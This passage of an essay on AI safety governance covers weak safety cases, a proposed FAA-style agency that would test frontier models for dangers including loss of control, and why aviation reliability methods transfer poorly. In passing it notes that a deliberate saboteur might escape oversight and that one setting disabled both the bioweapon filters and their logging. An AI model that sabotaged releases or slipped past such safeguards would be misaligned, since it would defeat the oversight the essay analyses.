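These examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, so they don't establish that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice, and Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. But CrowdStrike's update shows that a single change, approved in the ordinary way, can do enormous damage. Google had simply asserted that normal oversight would prevent that, and outsiders could challenge the assertion because Google had written it down.

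The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually starts from the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a recent safety case, but an official inquiry found that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety". They also object that AI developers tend to write the case after building the model and to base it on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only one check on those choices.

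### An FAA for AI

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the United States regulate the most powerful models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private tester licensed by the government, would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

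This would fill the gap that share prices leave. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts Amodei's plan with Hassabis's, which starts with voluntary tests, and with Sam Altman's preference for an international forum like the one that oversees nuclear energy. It also reports that the US government had already intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to leading models. The choice may therefore be between written and improvised rules for stopping a release.

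Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the US against China. The delay is a real drawback, since the FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft and an AI developer may release several models in a single year. A deadline for the tester's decision would help, as long as a missed deadline didn't count as approval.

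Aviation regulators' methods would be harder to copy than their powers. Regulators expect any failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a plane for that long, so engineers calculate the odds from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. AI models have no parts with known failure rates, and their safeguards may not be independent. For example, one setting at Anthropic switched off both the bioweapon filters and their log.

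Approval can also give false reassurance. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. An AI agency would probably have to rely on developers' experts even more.

The agency would also need standards to certify against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal for describing its plan to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments. Until those exist, an agency could block releases for reasons that don't depend on a disputed score, such as a missing test, an unsigned report or a safeguard that fails when an inspector tries it.
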